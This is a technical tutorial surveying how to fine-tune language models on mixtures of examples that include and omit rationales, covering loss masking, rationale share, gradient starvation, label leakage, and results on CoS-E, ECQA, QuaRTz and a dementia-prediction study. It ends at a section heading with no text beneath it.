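# Training a Model to Decide With or Without an Explanation: Mixing Examples That Include and Omit Rationales

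## What a rationale is and where it can stand in a training example

A language model can learn a decision task, such as picking the right answer to a question, from examples that contain only an input and its correct answer. It can also learn from examples that include a rationale, a text that explains why the answer is correct. A developer can mix the two kinds to train one model to work in two modes. In direct mode, the model answers from the input alone. In explained mode, it answers after a rationale, which either a person supplies or the model writes.

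The training method is supervised fine-tuning. A developer takes a model that has already learned to continue text and trains it further on pairs of an input and a desired output. The text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training raises the probability of the token that does come next. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) writes the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as a sum over the tokens of the text:

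loss = −Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

A token that the model was sure of adds almost nothing to this sum, and a token it thought improbable adds a lot.

Developers usually leave some tokens out of the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends zero loss on the prompt, because the model should learn to give the response, not to predict the user's question. *CODEBLOCK* (2026), a paper on training models to write code, uses a mask that assigns each token a 0 or a 1. A token with a 0 stays in the context and so influences every later prediction, but it adds nothing to the loss. Whether a rationale's tokens get a 0 or a 1 is therefore most of the technical difference between giving a model the rationale and teaching it to write one.

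### One question in five formats

In this section, x is the input, r is the rationale and y is the answer. One question in CoS-E, a dataset of commonsense questions with human explanations, asks what would not be true of a basketball that has a hole in it but keeps its general shape. The options are punctured, popular in America, full of air, gone, and round. The answer is "full of air", and the annotator's rationale was "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it." A training example can combine these pieces in five ways.

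| Format | What the model gets | What the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| x → y | question and options | full of air |
| x, r → y | question and options, then "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" | full of air |
| x → r, y | question and options | Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it. Answer: full of air |
| x → y, r | question and options | full of air. Explanation: air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it |
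| x → r | question and options | Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it |

The first row is a rationale-free example, and training only on such examples is label-only training. The second is a rationale-conditioned example. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) builds both from one template: the question follows the word "context", the choices follow "options", and in the second format the rationale follows "explanation". The third and fourth rows are the rationale-first and label-first orders.

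In a model that reads and writes one continuous text, the second and third rows can consist of exactly the same tokens in the same order. Only the mask differs. The loss on a rationale-first example splits into two parts:

−log p(r, y | x) = −log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r)

The first part is the loss of the fifth row and the second part is the loss of the second row, so a rationale-first example trains the model to write the reason and also to use it. The label-first order splits differently:

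−log p(y, r | x) = −log p(y | x) − log p(r | x, y)

Here the first part is the loss of a rationale-free example. The model outputs "full of air" before the reason, so the reason cannot help with that answer. Reasons seen in training can have helped only by changing the weights. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) used this order for an early model with an optional explanation. When the input began with the word "explain", the training target was the label followed by a reason; otherwise, it was the label alone. They trained one model on both kinds of example at once.

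The model could also decide from the rationale alone, without the question. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) tested this on human-written rationales. On the five-option version of CoS-E, accuracy was 68.63% when the model got the rationale and answer choices, and 80.84% when it also got the question. A remark about air and holes is meant to complete a question and is often ambiguous without it, so x stays in every row of the table.

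### Where the rationales come from

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets with explanations and sorts the explanations into three types: highlights, which mark words in the input; free text; and structured explanations, which follow set rules, such as forming a chain of facts. The basketball reason has to be free text because highlighting words in the question would not supply the fact about holes. Much of the research on optional rationales uses three free-text datasets.

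e-SNLI adds reasons to SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, showed 6,325 crowd workers the pairs with their correct labels and asked for explanations that make sense on their own. They preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to a sentence that only someone with the pair in view could follow. They also sent back explanations that merely poured the two sentences into a template, 11% of the total. By their own grading of a sample, 9.62% of the final explanations are wrong, and for entailment pairs the figure is 19.55%, partly because workers often gave one reason where the pair needed several.

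CoS-E is smaller and much rougher. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, took questions from an existing test, CommonsenseQA, showed one annotator per question the correct answer, and asked why it was the most appropriate. The five-option version has 9,741 training questions and 1,221 development questions. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" is the explanation for 529 different questions, probably all written by a single annotator. Sun and colleagues sorted the development rationales by hand and found that 88.45% of them add no background knowledge and 44.80% only give away the answer, which is a plain case of label leakage. The basketball rationale is among the 4.83% that add knowledge without giving away the answer, so it is far better than the typical one.

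ECQA covers the same questions with new explanations, which argue for the right option and against the wrong ones. When Sun and colleagues had people compare the two datasets on 120 questions, the raters found useful background knowledge in 85.8% of the ECQA rationales and 30.0% of the CoS-E ones. They also judged that 83.3% of the ECQA rationales leaked the answer, against 43.3% for CoS-E. Because the better explanations also leak more, it is harder to tell whether a model benefits from the knowledge or from the leaked answer.

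### Two probabilities in one network

A model that trains on the first two rows of the table has to learn two conditional distributions with one set of weights: p(y|x) for direct mode and p(y|x,r) for explained mode. When the rationale is unknown, probability theory connects them:

p(y|x) = Σ_r p(r|x) p(y|x,r)

In words, the probability of an answer is the average of its probabilities given each possible rationale, weighted by how probable each rationale is for the input. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that only two rationales are possible for the basketball question. The remark about air has probability 0.7 and makes the right answer, "full of air", 95% probable. The other rationale is irrelevant, has probability 0.3, and leaves the right answer 40% probable. Direct mode should then give "full of air" a probability of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.785. *Amortizing intractable inference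 in large language models* (2023) describes going through a rationale as useful when p(y|x) is harder to model than p(r|x) and p(y|x,r), because it replaces one difficult inference with a chain of easier ones.

A network does not automatically satisfy the equation. For this reason, *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the answer probability that results from summing over all the reasoning a model might write from the probability that the same model gives when it answers without reasoning. The two can differ, and nothing in the loss on the first two rows makes them agree. Rationale-free examples train the left side of the equation, rationale-conditioned examples train one factor on the right, and neither kind trains p(r|x). Whether training on one task helps the other must therefore be measured, and it depends partly on the rationale share, the fraction of training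 examples that include a rationale.

The annotators of e-SNLI and CoS-E knew the correct answer when they wrote their rationales, so these gold rationales come from p(r|x,y), not p(r|x). Rajani and colleagues' results on the three-option version of CoS-E show how much this can matter. Their classifier reached 63.8% without explanations, 65.5% with human explanations in training only, and 89.8% with them in both training and evaluation. They call the last setting unfair because the explainer had seen the answer, and report it only as an upper bound. A model that has learned to rely on such rationales may do badly with one whose writer had to guess the answer. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) describes a related mismatch for models that write their own reasoning: if the training samples come from a process that sees the answer, the model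 gets too little training on some of the reasoning it will produce without the answer.

When the aim is to teach a model to write rationales, the training rationales can be written with knowledge of the answer. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) derives this from the sum over rationales that gives p(y|x). If the step from rationale to answer is fixed, the way to raise p(y|x) is to make the model more likely to write rationales that fit both the question and its known answer.

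### Explanations as inputs, targets or priors

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, put the many uses of explanations into one scheme. They treat training as a search for the weights θ that are most probable given the inputs X and the answers Y:

p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) p(θ)

An explanation can enter at any of the three places on the right. As a target, it joins Y, and the model learns to produce it. As an input, it joins X, or it is an unseen variable that the model has to sum over, as in the previous equation. As a prior, it changes p(θ), which describes which weights are plausible before the model has seen any answers. For example, if someone explains that two names belong to spouses because "'s husband" appears between them, a developer can turn that explanation into a rule that labels more sentences or constrains the model. Priors have no row in the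 table because they act on the weights. The table's second row uses the rationale as an input, and the last two rows use it as a target. The rationale-first row uses it as both, since the model must produce the reason and then condition on it.

Hase and Bansal argue that the three roles can serve the same purpose. In their regression example, a yes-or-no variable sets the slope of a line. The predictions are the same whether the model receives that variable as a second input or someone uses it beforehand to pick the slope. They concede that this is a toy case and that text would need a more formal analysis. They favoured inputs over the other two roles because earlier attempts to use natural-language explanations as targets had not improved accuracy on the task itself.

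Collecting an explanation for each new input costs money and can leak the label, so their system instead searched the explanations of training examples, added the most relevant ones to the new input, and averaged the resulting predictions. This is the same sum over r, restricted to the few rationales the search finds.

To test it, they built an artificial task. Each input is a row of 20 integers, and the label depends on whether one integer occurs more often than another. The first two numbers in the row determine which integers to count. One is an index, with 500 possible values, that points to two pairs of integers, and the other is an indicator that picks one of the pairs. The explanation lists the index and both pairs. When trained on 5,000 rows, the language model RoBERTa stayed below 65% accuracy without explanations and got above 95% with retrieved explanations. Training on ten times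 as many rows without explanations raised its accuracy to only 87.11%.

The success depended heavily on the form of the input and the explanation. When Hase and Bansal removed the index from the input, which left the search with nothing easy to match on, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%. When the explanation named only the pair to count, which a person would find clearer, accuracy stayed near 75%.

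On real data, the method produced no gain that Hase and Bansal could distinguish from chance. With full training sets, accuracy went from 91.06% to 91.41% on e-SNLI, from 76.94% to 76.91% on SemEval and from 88.29% to 88.59% on TACRED. The task in SemEval and TACRED is to identify how two marked items in a sentence are related. More examples without explanations did help, and going from 5,000 to 10,000 on TACRED added 1.28 points. Hase and Bansal suggest that at least one of six conditions failed. The basic one is that the explanation must let the model infer something it could not infer equally well from the input. The others concern the search, such as the condition that an explanation for one input must be relevant to another.

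Of the three null results, e-SNLI's is the most informative because it had an explanation for every training pair. SemEval had only 203 explanations for its 7,016 training examples and TACRED had 169 for 68,124, so the explanations could have had little effect. In all three experiments, the model received only explanations written for other inputs. The experiments date from 2021, and Hase and Bansal expected later models to store more knowledge, which would leave less for an explanation to add, but also to interpret explanations better.

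### Why one model should have both modes

The model often has to decide without an explanation for the input at hand. Retrieval was a way around this difficulty, which remains. Hase and Bansal note that asking for an explanation is reasonable when a person is already working with the system, but may not be feasible when the goal is full automation. If a model has trained only on rationale-conditioned examples, an input without a rationale is unlike its training data. A model that writes its own rationale avoids this problem, but it must generate the whole text, token by token, before the answer, which takes time and computation.

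Rationales are often missing from the training data as well. Narang and colleagues designed their format partly for datasets in which every example has a label but only a few have explanations. *Latent Thought Flow* (2026), a method for reasoning without written steps, still treats the reference rationale as an optional part of each training example. A developer with such data already has a mixture, and can avoid it only by discarding either the unexplained examples or the explanations.

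Label-only training would avoid all this, but people want reasons for some decisions. Wiegreffe and Marasović list debugging, checks for bias and fairness, and tests of robustness among the uses of a model that justifies its individual predictions. With a switch like the word "explain", a reviewer can ask for a reason only where a decision looks doubtful. The explanation may still not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what determined the answer. Narang and colleagues warned that their own model could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation that has little to do with how it reached its prediction.

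## Rationales as an optional input: how the mixture changes decisions

The simplest mixture leaves the writing of rationales to people and trains the model only to decide. It combines rationale-free examples with rationale-conditioned ones, and the loss covers the answer alone. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take an input x, its correct answer y and its gold rationale r.
2. With probability ρ, the rationale share, place r after x in the prompt. Otherwise, omit r and the word that introduces it.
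3. Compute the loss on the tokens of y only.
4. Adjust the weights and move on to the next example.

Averaged over the random choice in step 2, the loss on one example is:

loss = −ρ log p(y | x, r) − (1 − ρ) log p(y | x)

The part with r trains explained mode, and the part without it trains direct mode. A model with unlimited data and capacity would learn the same behaviour for any share ρ strictly between 0 and 1, because it could fit the two distributions separately. Real models have limited data and capacity, so the share can matter a great deal. At ρ = 1, the direct part disappears, and the model's behaviour without a rationale becomes a side effect of training with one.

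### Why a share of 100% starves direct mode

That side effect can be bad because of how the loss corrects the model. The network gives each possible answer a raw score and turns the scores into probabilities. If the correct answer has probability p, the loss pushes its score up with a strength of 1 − p, called the error signal. The weight changes on that example scale with this signal.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the rationale for the basketball question includes the statement that the ball is no longer full of air. A model that has learned to pick answers out of rationales gives "full of air" a probability of 0.98, so the error signal is 0.02. From the question alone, the same model gives it a probability of 0.40, so the error signal is 0.60, or 30 times as large. If all 100 examples in a set like this include rationales, the total signal is 100 × 0.02, or 2. If only 30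 include them, the total is 30 × 0.02 + 70 × 0.60, or 42.6, and nearly all of it comes from the examples without rationales. So when every example includes a rationale, the weights used to work out an answer from the question hardly train, even though the model is still far from able to answer in direct mode.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) analysed this effect in general in *Gradient Starvation*. In a small demonstration, they trained a network to separate two groups of points in a plane, where both coordinates carried useful information. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate the groups, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Neither longer training nor several standard remedies for overfitting changed this. They also prove, for a simplified network with two classes and two linked features, that strengthening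 the dominant feature reduces what the network learns from the weaker one. They note that this can be useful if the dominant feature is still present at test time, but in direct mode the rationale is absent.

Results on CoS-E suggest how dominant a rationale can be. On the three-option version, Rajani and colleagues got 84.5% accuracy from a classifier that saw only the human explanation and the answer choices, about five points below their result with the question included. Wiegreffe and colleagues found a larger gap of 12 points on the five-option version.

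### Accuracy at six rationale shares

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned T5-base, a text-to-text model with about 220 million parameters, with rationales included in 0, 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100% of the training examples. They tested every model with and without rationales. On CommonsenseQA, the rationales came from either CoS-E or ECQA, and 5% was about 490 rationales. For 5% to 30%, they averaged results over three random choices of which examples kept their rationales. They also shuffled the sentences within each ECQA rationale to remove a shortcut explained below.

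The other dataset, QuaRTz, has 2,695 training and 783 test questions about how quantities relate, each with two options. One question asks whether a box of feathers is lighter or heavier than a box of bricks. Its rationale is the general statement that a denser substance weighs more for the same volume. These rationales were written so that they would not reveal the answer.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Each pair of columns covers one source of rationales. The test prompt omits the rationales in the first column and includes them in the second.

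| Rationale share | CoS-E: without | CoS-E: with | ECQA, shuffled: without | ECQA, shuffled: with | QuaRTz: without | QuaRTz: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (label-only) | 57.0 | 46.1 | 57.0 | 55.0 | 70.9 | 38.3 |
| 5% | 53.8 | 72.5 | 54.1 | 86.4 | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| 10% | 54.4 | 76.0 | 54.1 | 93.0 | 67.8 | 70.6 |
| 20% | 53.6 | 77.2 | 53.3 | 94.7 | 68.0 | 69.7 |
| 30% | 53.1 | 77.4 | 52.9 | 95.5 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
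| 100% | 48.2 | 78.5 | 38.1 | 96.6 | 64.7 | 81.5 |

No mixture beat label-only training in direct mode. When 5% of the examples included rationales, accuracy fell about three points on CommonsenseQA and nearly five on QuaRTz, and raising the share to 30% reduced it little or no further. A shortage of rationale-free examples cannot explain this pattern, since at 5% the model still had 95% of them. The label-only run on CommonsenseQA may have scored high by chance. With 1,221 test questions, the sampling error on an accuracy of 57% is about 1.4 points, and both sets of CommonsenseQA results share that single baseline. But accuracy also dropped on QuaRTz, which has its own baseline, so a small real effect seems more likely.

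The large drops in direct-mode accuracy came when 100% of the training examples included rationales, and their size depended on the kind of rationale. Accuracy fell to 48.2% with CoS-E, 38.1% with shuffled ECQA and 31.4% with ECQA in its original order, where random guessing would get 20%. The questions and the number of examples were the same in all three cases. Accuracy fell further when the answer was easier to get from the rationale, as gradient starvation predicts. If the drops came only from the model never having seen a prompt without a rationale, they should have been about equal.

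In an older experiment, Rajani and colleagues trained the language model BERT with CoS-E explanations and tested it without them on the five-option questions. Its accuracy rose from 56.7% to 58.2%, whereas T5 lost almost nine points under nearly the same conditions. This may be because BERT scores each option in a separate copy of the question, while T5 writes its answer out, but neither paper tests this. The 1.5-point gain could also be chance, since it has no error estimate.

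The top row of the table shows that a model has to learn how to use a rationale. In explained mode, the label-only model lost 11 points on CommonsenseQA, where it received CoS-E rationales, and 33 points on QuaRTz. Its 38.3% accuracy on QuaRTz is below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because T5 generates free text and an unfamiliar prompt can make it write something that is neither option. Including rationales in 5% of the training examples was enough to repair this, and on CommonsenseQA it raised explained-mode accuracy far above the best direct result.

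A few hundred rationales greatly changed the results on datasets where rationales leak the answer, but had little effect on QuaRTz, where they do not. At shares of 5, 10 and 20%, the QuaRTz model given a rationale did no better than the label-only model without one, and at 30% it was ahead by less than a point. Only the full share gave a clear gain (10.6 points), and accuracy in direct mode then fell to its lowest level.

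### Label leakage

A rationale leaks the label when it gives away the correct answer without supplying knowledge that helps to reach it. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a yes-or-no question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The gold rationale supplies the facts that he is a person and that people can ride horses. A leaky rationale just states that the answer is true, and a vacuous one rewrites the question and its answer as a single statement. On questions of this type, the gold rationales raised a T5 model's accuracy by 13.8 points, the vacuous ones by 37.6 and the leaky ones by 40.6.

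A rise in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the model learned anything from a rationale. Jiang and colleagues propose a different measure. They first use a small model to predict the answer from the rationale alone. The words it relies on probably leak the answer. They then generate versions of the rationale in which those words change, and train the evaluating model to predict equally well from every version, so that it has to ignore the leak. On their scale, the gold rationales score 0.115 and the leaky ones 0.038, reversing the earlier ranking.

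Leakage is not a defect for a human reader, since explanations naturally lead to their answers, as Sun and colleagues point out. But copying an answer is easier for a model to learn than applying a fact, and models are good at finding something to copy. In an experiment by Rajani and colleagues, people who saw only the explanation and the three options picked the annotator's answer 52% of the time. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) estimates that about 85% of the explanations in the same version of CoS-E, and about 97% of those in e-SNLI, leak the answer to a trained T5 model.

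A model with this habit also follows wrong rationales. Rajani and colleagues rewrote 50 explanations to be misleading, and accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, well below the 50% of a model without explanations.

ECQA's rationales give away the answer in a second, less visible way, by always discussing the correct option first. For example, one question asks what you wait alongside in a reception area, and its rationale discusses people, the correct answer, before ruling out motels, hotels, chairs and hospitals. A model can get the answer by picking the option the rationale discusses first.

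To test for this shortcut, Sun and colleagues also trained models on ECQA rationales in their original order. At a share of 30%, accuracy was 97.5% on test rationales in that order and 66.9% when their sentences were shuffled. A model trained on shuffled rationales scored about 95.5% on both. Even models trained only on CoS-E did better with the original order. At a share of 20%, they reached 83.4% on ordered ECQA rationales and 62.7% on shuffled ones, probably because they had learned from CoS-E to choose whichever option the rationale mentions first. Shuffling removes the link between position and answer, but a shuffled ECQA rationale still affirms one option and rejects four, so the 86.4% and 96.6% in the table above still largely measure leakage.

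### How much of the 47% gain is real

Sun and colleagues report in their abstract that including rationales in only 5% of training examples improves performance by 47.22% on CoS-E and 57.14% on ECQA, after controlling for rationales that leak the answer without adding information. They derived the CoS-E figure by sorting the test rationales into four kinds. The next table shows accuracy for each kind, always with the rationale in the test prompt.

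| Kind of CoS-E rationale | Test questions | Label-only training | 5% share | 100% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds knowledge, does not leak | 59 | 40.7 | 59.9 | 71.2 |
| Adds knowledge and leaks | 82 | 46.3 | 87.4 | 97.6 |
| Neither adds knowledge nor leaks | 533 | 46.0 | 54.7 | 58.0 |
| Leaks without adding knowledge | 547 | 46.8 | 89.0 | 96.3 |

The 47% is the relative increase from 40.68% to 59.89% in the top row, a gain of 19.2 percentage points. Both accuracies were measured on 59 questions, of which the label-only model got 24 right and the 5% models got about 35 right on average. One question changes a model's accuracy by 1.7 points, and the accuracies of the three 5% models had a standard deviation of 5.2 points.

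The choice of baseline matters more than the sample size. The 40.68% is the label-only model's score with a rationale in its prompt, a format it was not trained on. Without rationales, the same model scored 57.0% on the whole test. Sun and colleagues do not report its score without rationales on these 59 questions, which would be the natural comparison.

The third row roughly shows how much the format alone contributes. Its rationales are remarks like "This word is most relevant", which cannot help answer a question, but a 5% share still raised accuracy with them from 46.0% to 54.7%. Learning the format could therefore account for nearly nine of the 19 points in the top row, leaving about ten points, or six questions, for the knowledge in the rationales.

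The evidence for a real benefit is stronger at larger shares, where accuracy in the top row is between 69% and 74%. When Rajani and colleagues used only explanations that share no word with any answer option, accuracy on the three-option questions was also higher, at 67.6% against 63.8% without explanations. Together with the 10.6-point gain on QuaRTz at full share, this suggests that knowledge in a rationale does help, but by closer to 5 or 10 points than the 30 or 40 from leaking rationales.

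The ECQA figure of 57.14% is also a relative gain, from 54.95% to 86.35%. It covers the full test set, including the leaking rationales, so it is not controlled for leakage. Compared with the 57.0% that label-only training reaches in direct mode, the gain is 29 points.

### Dropping the question as well as the explanation

Hase and colleagues arrived at a similar mixture for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will answer, and they used a T5 model as the observer. Its training target was the other model's output, right or wrong. To separate the contributions of the question and the explanation, they needed an observer that could predict from both texts, from the question alone and from the explanation alone. (They built a leakage-adjusted score from these predictions, which belongs with methods for making answers depend on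 explanations.)

In each training batch, they removed the whole question from some randomly chosen examples and the whole explanation from others. Without this step, the observer relied too heavily on explanations. When given only the question, it did worse than a model trained on questions alone. They give no figures for the shortfall, but T5 failed in the same way at a share of 100% in the CoS-E and ECQA experiments.

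Their recipe adds a third part to the mixed loss:

loss = −a log p(y | x, r) − b log p(y | x) − c log p(y | r)

They tuned the weights a, b and c to maximize accuracy with either text alone, while keeping accuracy with both texts within one percentage point of its best value. For CoS-E this gave 0.5, 0.5 and 0, an ordinary mixture with a rationale share of 50%. For e-SNLI it gave 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Both settings weight direct and explained prediction equally. Sun and colleagues tested nothing between 30% and 100%, so these values are useful evidence that a share of about half can work. However, y here is another model's answer, so the best weights for predicting correct answers could differ.

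### Whether the mixture can improve direct mode

In all these experiments, mixtures at best limited the damage to direct mode. Two experiments from 2025 show that training with optional text can do better, though neither used rationales.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained language models from scratch with the source site's web address in front of training documents, and excluded the address from the loss. They then tested a model with 1.6 billion parameters on ten tasks without addresses. Its average score was 55.7 after ordinary training, 50.3 when every training document had an address, and 56.4 when 90% of them did. The best score, 56.7, came from keeping the same proportions but putting all the documents without addresses at the end of training.

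Even a share of 90% did no harm here, and the order of the examples made a small difference. The scores come from single runs, though Gao and colleagues estimate that the variation between runs is low. The comparison with rationales is limited because an address does not reveal the text that follows. Random strings worked just as well as addresses, as long as documents from the same site shared a string. The benefit therefore seems to come from grouping related documents, which a rationale for a single question does not do.

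*On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora, 2025) reports an experiment that is closer to learning from explanations. It uses an invented translation task with five steps, each of which shifts a string of characters by one place and then replaces every pair of characters with another pair, according to a phrasebook. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, had to output the final string without writing down the intermediate ones. During training, its prompt contained the phrasebook entries that the input required, except for a random 20% that were left out each time. There was again no loss on these entries.

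After this training, the model translated new strings perfectly with no phrasebook in the prompt, and it needed about a tenth as many examples as label-only training. Leaving entries out was essential. In a separate check, Zhu and colleagues found that the model memorised an entry only if its absence raised the loss. This fits the starvation argument: while the prompt supplies an entry, storing it in the weights does not lower the loss. A schedule that raised the proportion of missing entries from 0 to 100% over the first 60% of training, then kept it there, worked even faster.

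They also studied a simplified model to find out why this works so well. When only one entry is missing, the correction to the weights points clearly to that entry. The correction becomes less accurate as more entries are missing. In this model, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of translation steps under label-only training, but only slightly faster than linearly with a search procedure that drops entries one at a time.

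This success depended on several conditions, and CoS-E and ECQA do not meet all of them. The model had already been trained to use phrasebooks in its prompt, and the method failed without that training. The entries were correct and applied to every input, whereas a remark about one basketball may not help with any other question. Zhu and colleagues also removed only parts of the explanation, while the usual mixture removes all of it. Dropping single sentences from rationales might therefore improve direct mode more than dropping whole rationales, but a result on an artificial task is only weak evidence for this.

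Evidence is mixed on whether rationales in training help direct mode on real classification tasks. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested four small language models on 14 versions of six tasks, using highlights as rationales instead of free text. The study used the rationales in a second loss rather than in the prompt. This loss pushed the model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each word, towards the highlighted words. At test time the models got plain inputs.

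On average over three runs, the highlights improved BERT on 6 of the 14 task versions, Pythia on 7, ModernBERT on 8 and GPT-Neo on 6. When Kamp and colleagues resampled the runs, 83% of these gains held up for BERT, 43% for Pythia, 25% for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo, leaving reliable gains in 10 of the 56 combinations of model and task version. The clearest was in BERT's detection of arguments in text, where its score rose by 14% on topics absent from training but by only 1% on familiar topics. The other three models showed no reliable gain on either version of that task.

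A developer would like to know in advance which rationales will help. Kamp and colleagues tested a common candidate called sufficiency, which compares the model's confidence in the correct answer when it sees the full input with its confidence when it sees only the highlighted words:

sufficiency = p(y | full input) − p(y | highlighted words)

A sufficiency score near zero means that the highlighted words are enough by themselves. The researchers expected such rationales to be the most useful in training. For BERT, the correlation across tasks had the expected sign but was far from significant (−0.49, p = 0.33), and the other models showed a weak correlation or none. For individual inputs, the relation was often reversed, and the models tended to be right more often where the words outside the rationale mattered most. Sufficiency is therefore a poor guide to which rationales belong in a training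 set.

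## When the model must write the rationale itself

The mixtures described so far rely on rationales that people wrote. For a new input in explained mode, the model usually has to write the rationale itself. The annotators knew the correct answer when they wrote, but the model must write without it, so its rationale may support the wrong option.

A short formula gives the cost. Let g be the chance that the model's own rationale points to the right answer, a the accuracy after such a rationale, and b the accuracy after one that points elsewhere. Then:

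accuracy in use = g × a + (1 − g) × b

Training on gold rationales raises a but does little for b. On ECQA, a T5 model trained with a gold rationale in every example got about 97% right when it was also given gold rationales at test time. If that model always followed the rationale, b would be 0, and g would have to reach 59% to match the 57% accuracy of a model trained only on labels and tested without rationales.

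### How a wrong reason becomes a wrong answer

One CommonsenseQA question asks where adults use glue sticks. The options are classroom, desk drawer, at school, office and kitchen drawer, and the right answer is "office". Sun and colleagues fine-tuned T5-base to write rationales in the style of CoS-E, and for this question it wrote "glue sticks are used at school".

The mistake in that sentence comes after "glue sticks are used", where the model writing the rationale has to name a place and chooses among the options using only the question, just as in direct mode. The sentence also leaves out the detail that mattered, the question's mention of adults. The answering model then reads the question together with this sentence. If it has learned to copy whichever option a rationale singles out, it will answer "at school", even though it might have answered correctly without the sentence.

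A writer trained on ECQA made a similar mistake in a longer rationale. It wrote that adults work in offices, but also that adults use glue sticks in a classroom. False rationales can also lead to right answers. For a question about what could go on top of wood, the CoS-E writer produced "carpets are made of wood", which is untrue but includes the correct option.

Sun and colleagues used both writer models to generate rationales for every training and test question, then trained answering models with these rationales included in 5% to 100% of the training examples. Accuracy was 43.9% to 44.9% with the CoS-E writer's rationales and 44.6% to 45.7% with the ECQA writer's. These accuracies are 11 to 13 points lower than the 57.0% from label-only training.

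These answering models had trained on machine-written rationales, so the mismatch should have been smaller than after training on human-written ones. It may have survived because each rationale-writing model had trained for 30 passes on the human rationales for the same training questions and could partly reproduce them from memory, which it couldn't do for test questions. Consistent with this, the same answering models reached up to 93.4% when given human ECQA rationales at test time, so they had evidently learned to rely on the rationales. A cleaner experiment would have the rationale-writing model explain only questions it had not trained on.

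### Dementia prediction with well-written rationales

T5-base is a small model from 2019, and its rationales are often bad. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, found a similar loss with much better rationales. Their models had to predict from a health record whether a person would receive a first dementia diagnosis within five years. The data came from UK Biobank, a large British health database, and covered 42,566 people, of whom 8,802 were later diagnosed and the rest were controls with a similar distribution of sex and age. Each record lists diagnoses, test results and habits, with the person's age at each. Records average 17.7 entries out of 1,167 possible ones, and the records of people later diagnosed stop at least a year before the diagnosis.

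GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, wrote the training rationales. It was given each record with the correct label and had to explain the label using only evidence in the record. For one man who later developed dementia, it cited an alcohol-related disorder, epilepsy, low scores on cognitive tests and a disease of the brain's blood vessels at 73. Some training targets contained only the label. Others put a rationale before the label, either six to eight sentences of free text or three fixed steps.

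Su and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the more reasoning-oriented Qwen3-8B. For each model, they combined the three target formats with three training-set sizes, four learning rates and seven ways of picking output tokens, which makes 504 configurations across both models.

The study's main measure, ROC-AUC, shows how well a model ranks people by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen future patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two future patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two controls score 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four patient-control pairs are in the right order, so ROC-AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. The study calculated each person's score by comparing the model's preference for the tokens 0 and 1 at the point where it outputs its final answer.

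Mean ROC-AUC was 0.734 for label-only training, 0.604 with free rationales and 0.592 with three-step rationales. The 504 configurations come from 72 fine-tuned models, each run in seven ways, so they provide less independent evidence than 504 separate models would. But the gap is wide enough that even the best free-rationale configuration, at 0.698, scored below the label-only median of 0.755. More data did not close the gap. Going from 1,533 to 15,323 examples raised ROC-AUC by 0.065 for label-only training and by 0.030 for training with free rationales. Qwen3-8B was the better model after label-only training but the worse one after training with rationales.

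A clinical expert rated a sample of the rationales for logic, biomedical correctness, relevance to dementia and fidelity to the record, and the average ratings were between 7.00 and 8.67. This is some evidence that the rationales were not poor, but it is one person's judgement of their medical soundness. A medically sound rationale can still be useless for telling future patients from controls.

A second check put rationales in the prompt. Without fine-tuning, the two models averaged 0.552 when they answered directly and 0.563 when they reasoned first. The average rose to 0.648 with five worked examples in the prompt, each containing a record, a rationale and a probability. Su and colleagues conclude that the rationales contain useful information. That is plausible, but they did not test the same prompts without rationales, so the records and probabilities may account for some of the gain.

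The most informative experiment kept the free rationales unchanged and moved the label in front of them. It gave these ROC-AUC values:

| Model | Label-only | Rationale-first | Label-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

With 853 test records, the sampling error on each value is about 0.02. Label-first order therefore clearly beats rationale-first order, but its lead over label-only training could be due to chance. The 0.738 is higher than any value for free rationales in the main sweep, so some setting must have differed between the two experiments, and the values in this table are best compared with each other.

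### Why the reason hurt when it came first

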